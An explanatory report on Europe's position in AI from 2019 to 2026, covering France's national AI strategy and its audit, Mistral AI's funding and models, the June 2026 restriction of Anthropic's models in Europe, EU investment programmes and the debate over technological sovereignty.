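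The Jean Zay supercomputer, which opened in 2019, gave laboratories and companies cheap or free computing power. It started at 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), when the American supercomputer Summit had 200. The state had expanded it to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but demand exceeded capacity after every expansion.

The Court found much less to praise outside the laboratories. In one programme, companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve, but used the results in only about one case in ten. Projects in the ministries remained isolated. The strategy attracted fewer foreign researchers than the government had hoped, and some of those involved blamed low salaries, which Villani had wanted to address by doubling starting pay. About a third of his recommendations had still largely not been carried out seven years later.

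France also missed an early chance in language models. The BigScience research project used public computing power to build the model Bloom, which the auditors considered similar in performance to OpenAI's GPT-3, but nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The Court blamed the project's weak management, which had failed to bring together a group of companies and enough money. Officials consulted scientists widely when they designed a new national research programme from late 2021, but generative AI still did not emerge as a priority.

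The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy. The government cut the phase's budget by about a third from the amount first announced, to €1.055 billion, and set aside only €10 million of that to help businesses adopt AI. By June 2025 it had paid out €289 million. The main programme for research centres received its first commitment of funds three years after it was announced.

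Even so, the number of French AI start-ups had doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, though the index's method may partly explain a jump of eight places in one year. The Court judged that France had become one of Europe's leading countries in AI and could stand comparison with its competitors on most AI innovations, except for the United States and China ("États-Unis et Chine mis à part"), the two countries Alexandre had warned about. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, the deputy Antoine Valentin has since contrasted the audit with the government's presentation of France as a first-rank AI power.

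## Europe's position in AI from 2019 to 2026

The Court of Auditors made an exception for both the United States and China when it praised France, but the United States is now far ahead of China in private investment. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, put private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at nearly twelve times China's. In the 2016 McKinsey figures that the four senators cited, North America led all of Asia by only about two to one. The two comparisons cover different regions, and perhaps different kinds of deal, but the American lead has very probably grown. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, added that Chinese developers receive massive state support, which private investment figures exclude.

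Bradford's ratio leaves out Europe, but spending by individual companies gives an idea of its gap with the United States. She expected Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026, or more than €1.6 billion a day. According to *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026), Mistral AI, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known developer of AI models, is spending €4 billion on data centres. At the rate Bradford expected, the four American companies would together spend that much in about two and a half days.

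China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 150. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, matched that score in June 2026 with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. China was therefore at most eight months behind on this measure, and less if another Chinese model reached 150 earlier. OpenAI had reached 161 by April 2026.

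Researchers are harder to count. Bradford put China first in citations of AI papers and in patent applications, and the United States first in fundamental research, but papers and patents do not show where people work. Yann LeCun, Alexandre's own example of the brain drain, has since left Meta to start AMI Labs in Paris. It raised $1 billion in 2026, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* (2026). LeCun is unusually famous, however, and his move may not reflect a wider trend.

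### Whether user data decided the race

Alexandre expected AI to come from consumer platforms because they held data about their users. But OpenAI had no search engine, social network or online shop when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and neither did Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Language models learn mainly from text, much of it on the public web, and a new company can collect that text before it has customers.

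Mistral is the best European evidence that data about users was not decisive. It started in 2023 with no users, and less than two years later, in November 2024, its Large 2 model scored 129 on the Epoch index, the same as models that OpenAI and Alibaba had released that autumn. There were stronger models, some of them from the same two companies, and Large 2 ranked 11th of 93 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*.

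Keeping up has cost far more than catching up did. The best score on the index is now 167, and Large 2 has dropped to 171st of 260, as any two-year-old model would have. To stay near the top, a company has to train a new model every few months, each needing more chips and electricity than the last. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, has been a bigger obstacle for Europe than a shortage of data on clicks and purchases.

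The self-reinforcing lead that Alexandre described may still exist, with money in place of data. Users pay subscriptions and help the company attract investors, the company buys more chips, and the better model brings in more users. A start-up can compete with less money for a while if it finds a more efficient training method, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. But if it publishes the method, richer rivals can use it on more chips. The six largest American technology companies made about $500 billion in profit in 2024, according to Bradford.

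Those six are the GAFAM plus Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI and was worth $4,500 billion on the stock market in January 2026. GAFAM was therefore an incomplete but useful list of the companies to watch in 2019. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google financed Anthropic. Apple is the only GAFAM company not included in the $700 billion of spending. BATX proved less useful. Alibaba still makes strong models, but the list leaves out DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the start-up Moonshot. Overall, the acronyms identified the companies that would finance AI better than those that would build it, although Google has done both.

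### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the other two from Meta. Pailhès had hoped in 2019 that American laboratories in Paris might lead to start-ups like this.

Investors have put about €5.8 billion into Mistral over five main rounds. According to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral on them, the company raised €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing circuits onto chips, invested €1.3 billion in the 2025 round. It became Mistral's main shareholder with 11%, according to École Polytechnique (2025), where two of the founders studied. Capital Brief reported that ASML also agreed to use Mistral's models in its products,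 research and operations, and that ASML's finance chief joined Mistral's strategic committee.

Mistral's valuation grew by about 70% in the year after September 2025, which kept it level with OpenAI but left it further behind Anthropic, its other main American rival. In September 2025, The Daily Upside put Mistral at roughly $14 billion, OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. A year later the figures were $24 billion, $852 billion and $965 billion, according to the Reuters journalists Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. OpenAI was worth about 36 times as much as Mistral on both dates, while Anthropic went from 13 times as much to 40 times.

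Mistral's newest models are much better than its previous ones. On the testing company Artificial Analysis' own index, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 (*Mistral*), against 9 for Large 3 (*Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*). Part of the gain probably comes from Large 4 reasoning before it answers, which Large 3 did not do. Large 3 was below average even among open-weight models of its size and type. Mistral has not regained the position it had in late 2024, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

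Mistral may not need to lead the field to survive. European Business Magazine argued that its market is the customers OpenAI cannot serve, such as governments that refuse to put sensitive data on American servers. Mistral has more than 125 business customers and expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) noted that the company had published few financial details of its deals with those three groups. Serving such customers is closer to the business of Atos, Alexandre's example of the wrong sort of AI company, than to Google's.

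Mistral depends on foreigners for money and chips, and the chips matter more. Samsung led the 2026 funding round with PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists funds managed by BlackRock, the American investor a16z, the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The investors bought about a seventh of the company for €3 billion, and no single small shareholder can dictate its decisions. Nvidia is also a shareholder, but it has more influence over Mistral as the supplier of its chips, whose export the American government can restrict.

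Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mensch told reporters that Mistral would eventually rely entirely on capacity it builds itself. Mistral would then no longer depend on American cloud companies, though it would still need American chips.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the models, which came back on 1 July. Bradford's *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) describes how Europe lost one of the most powerful AI systems in the world overnight, when many of its companies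 were starting to rely on it.

Anthropic's models are closed, so customers never have a copy. A company in Lyon, for example, sends its requests over the internet to a server that Anthropic controls, where the model runs. When Anthropic switches a model off, every program the company has built on it stops working or has to use another model. If the company had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, its programs would have kept working on 12 June.

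No figures have turned up for how many European companies were affected or what the 19 days cost them. The losses must have varied a great deal. The order covered two models, so a firm that used them to draft letters could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's and accept slightly worse letters. But a firm that had built a product around what only those two models could do had no good substitute and no way of knowing that the ban would end in July.

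Thibout pointed out in 2019 that American companies' interests could differ from their government's. In this case they did, because Anthropic lost customers, but the government prevailed. This outcome fits the publisher's phrase "Washington and its GAFA" better than Thibout's picture of companies as independent powers. Europeans lost access to the service itself in June 2026, whereas the earlier fear about France's health data was that an American court could obtain them.

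Mistral benefited from the episode. Without naming Anthropic, its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters in September that there was "politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that Europe needed its own provider. He was raising money at the time, but his point still holds.

### Money announced and money spent

European governments had been promising a larger effort since September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness. He argued that Europe could not close its productivity gap with the United States through regulation alone, and called for investment in strategic technologies, energy and infrastructure.

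The largest promises came at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where Europe's "also-ran status" was painfully apparent, according to Fortune (2025). UnHerd (2025) reported that Macron announced a €109 billion package, with 35 sites for data centres, and declared France "back in the AI race". Companies and investors had pledged the €109 billion, which was not part of the French budget. The European Commission launched InvestAI with a target of €200 billion. More than 60 European companies signed a joint initiative on AI, and Macron started Current AI, a public-interest project with $400 million, according to Euronews (2025).

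Progress since then has been slower than the headlines suggested. Mealha reported that the Commission opened tenders in July 2026 for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, and hoped to unlock more than €30 billion for them. None is expected to operate before 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*, a Bloomberg article, put the Japanese group SoftBank's promised investment in French projects at up to €75 billion, a maximum that actual spending could fall well below.

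Electricity is one reason for the delay. Data centres use about 2.5% of Europe's electricity, and their capacity could rise from 12 gigawatts to nearly 28 by 2030, competing with electric cars and heat pumps for grid connections. On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a roadmap on AI and energy. FW.MEDIA's *La commission européenne passe d'une politique numérique à une politique industrielle* (2026) describes it as a move from regulating AI to building an industry, and as one of the first practical results of Draghi's report.

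In May 2026, the EU also agreed to postpone the strictest parts of the AI Act, its law on AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission now seems to partly agree with Alexandre, who had blamed regulators for Europe's weakness.

The newest programme is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven countries, including France and Germany, launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion and look beyond large language models. Its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and governments plan to add 100 million hours of graphics processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. This is a lot of computing for a public laboratory, but the private money comes to €160 million a year, which the four American companies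 spend in under three hours. EFAI also relies on an American chipmaker, AMD, as one of its founding partners.

The table separates what governments and companies announced from what is known to have followed.

| Programme | Announced | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| French package, February 2025 | €109 billion | Sites identified; no total for spending known |
| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | Gigafactory tenders opened in July 2026; no site running |
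| SoftBank in France | Up to €75 billion | No spending total known |
| Mistral's data centres | €4 billion | One running near Paris, another under construction in Sweden |
| EFAI, December 2026 | More than €1 billion | Launched on 2 December |

Adding up the middle column would give an unreliable total because the same private investment could count towards both a national package and a European one, and the programmes run for different numbers of years. France's slow spending in the second phase of its AI strategy is another reason to treat the figures with caution.

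The day after the EFAI launch, Macron called for further public and private investment to keep up with the United States and China, and warned companies against replacing young employees with AI assistants, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *8 gigantes europeos se alían en París para plantar cara* (2026) reported an alliance of eight European groups led by Airbus, ASML and Mistral. German ministers had earlier promoted the idea of an "Airbus of AI".

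If Nocetti was right in 2019 that adoption would count for more than sophistication, Europe's position depends on using AI as well as building it. Mealha put the share of EU businesses using AI at around 13.5%, the official EU figure for 2024. The share is probably higher now, but most European companies were still not using the American systems they could already buy.

### Broad or selective sovereignty

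Since June 2026, most people in French politics have accepted that dependence is a risk, but they disagree about how much of that dependence Europe should try to remove.

Mistral AI argues in its proposals for Europe that "controlling our AI and infrastructure is not optional". The French Tech Journal's *France’s AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit* reports that at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Mensch warned that concentrated power over AI threatened economic sovereignty and democracy, while Macron presented France and India as a third force. Mistral would gain from such a policy, but there is a serious argument for it. AI comes in layers, with models running in data centres and data centres running on chips. Europe would still be exposed if its models ran on American clouds or its clouds ran on American chips, because a foreign government could apply pressure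 through whichever layer Europe had neglected.

Technological sovereignty would be expensive, because Europe would have to duplicate the work of companies that spend $700 billion a year. It would have to start with chips, where Villani already thought in 2018 that the lag would be hard to make up. Bradford calls total technological sovereignty an illusion, but she also rejects resignation to what she calls vassalage and wants Europe to be selective. In her other article, she argues that Europe has leverage of its own. ASML is surely its best source of leverage, because Nvidia's most advanced chips cannot be made without the company's machines. But those machines contain American parts, and Washington has influence over where ASML sells them.

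A selective policy could set priorities by how quickly a cut-off would hurt and how long a replacement would take. Losing a closed model would disrupt a company within minutes, but one that keeps an open-weight model ready could be working again in days. Losing access to new chips would hurt more slowly because the old ones would keep running, but developing a European replacement would take many years. With medical records, the harm can't be reversed once a foreign court has seen the data. On this reasoning, Europe should first pay for backup models and European hosting for sensitive data, which are cheap protections. For chips, it would do better to bargain for access than to try to build a rival to Nvidia.

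A selective policy is risky because governments have to choose in advance what to support, and their record is poor. Villani underestimated the need for computing power, and French officials later overlooked generative AI. If ministers had followed Alexandre's advice in 2019 when choosing one thing to protect, they would have chosen consumer databases, and OpenAI would have overtaken them anyway. A broad policy protects against such mistakes but leaves less money for each layer.

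The EU will have to make some of these choices in its budget for 2028 to 2034. In November 2026, LeCun, the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable called for the budget to include investment in AI, according to Euronews' *Europe face à la révolution de l’IA* (2026).
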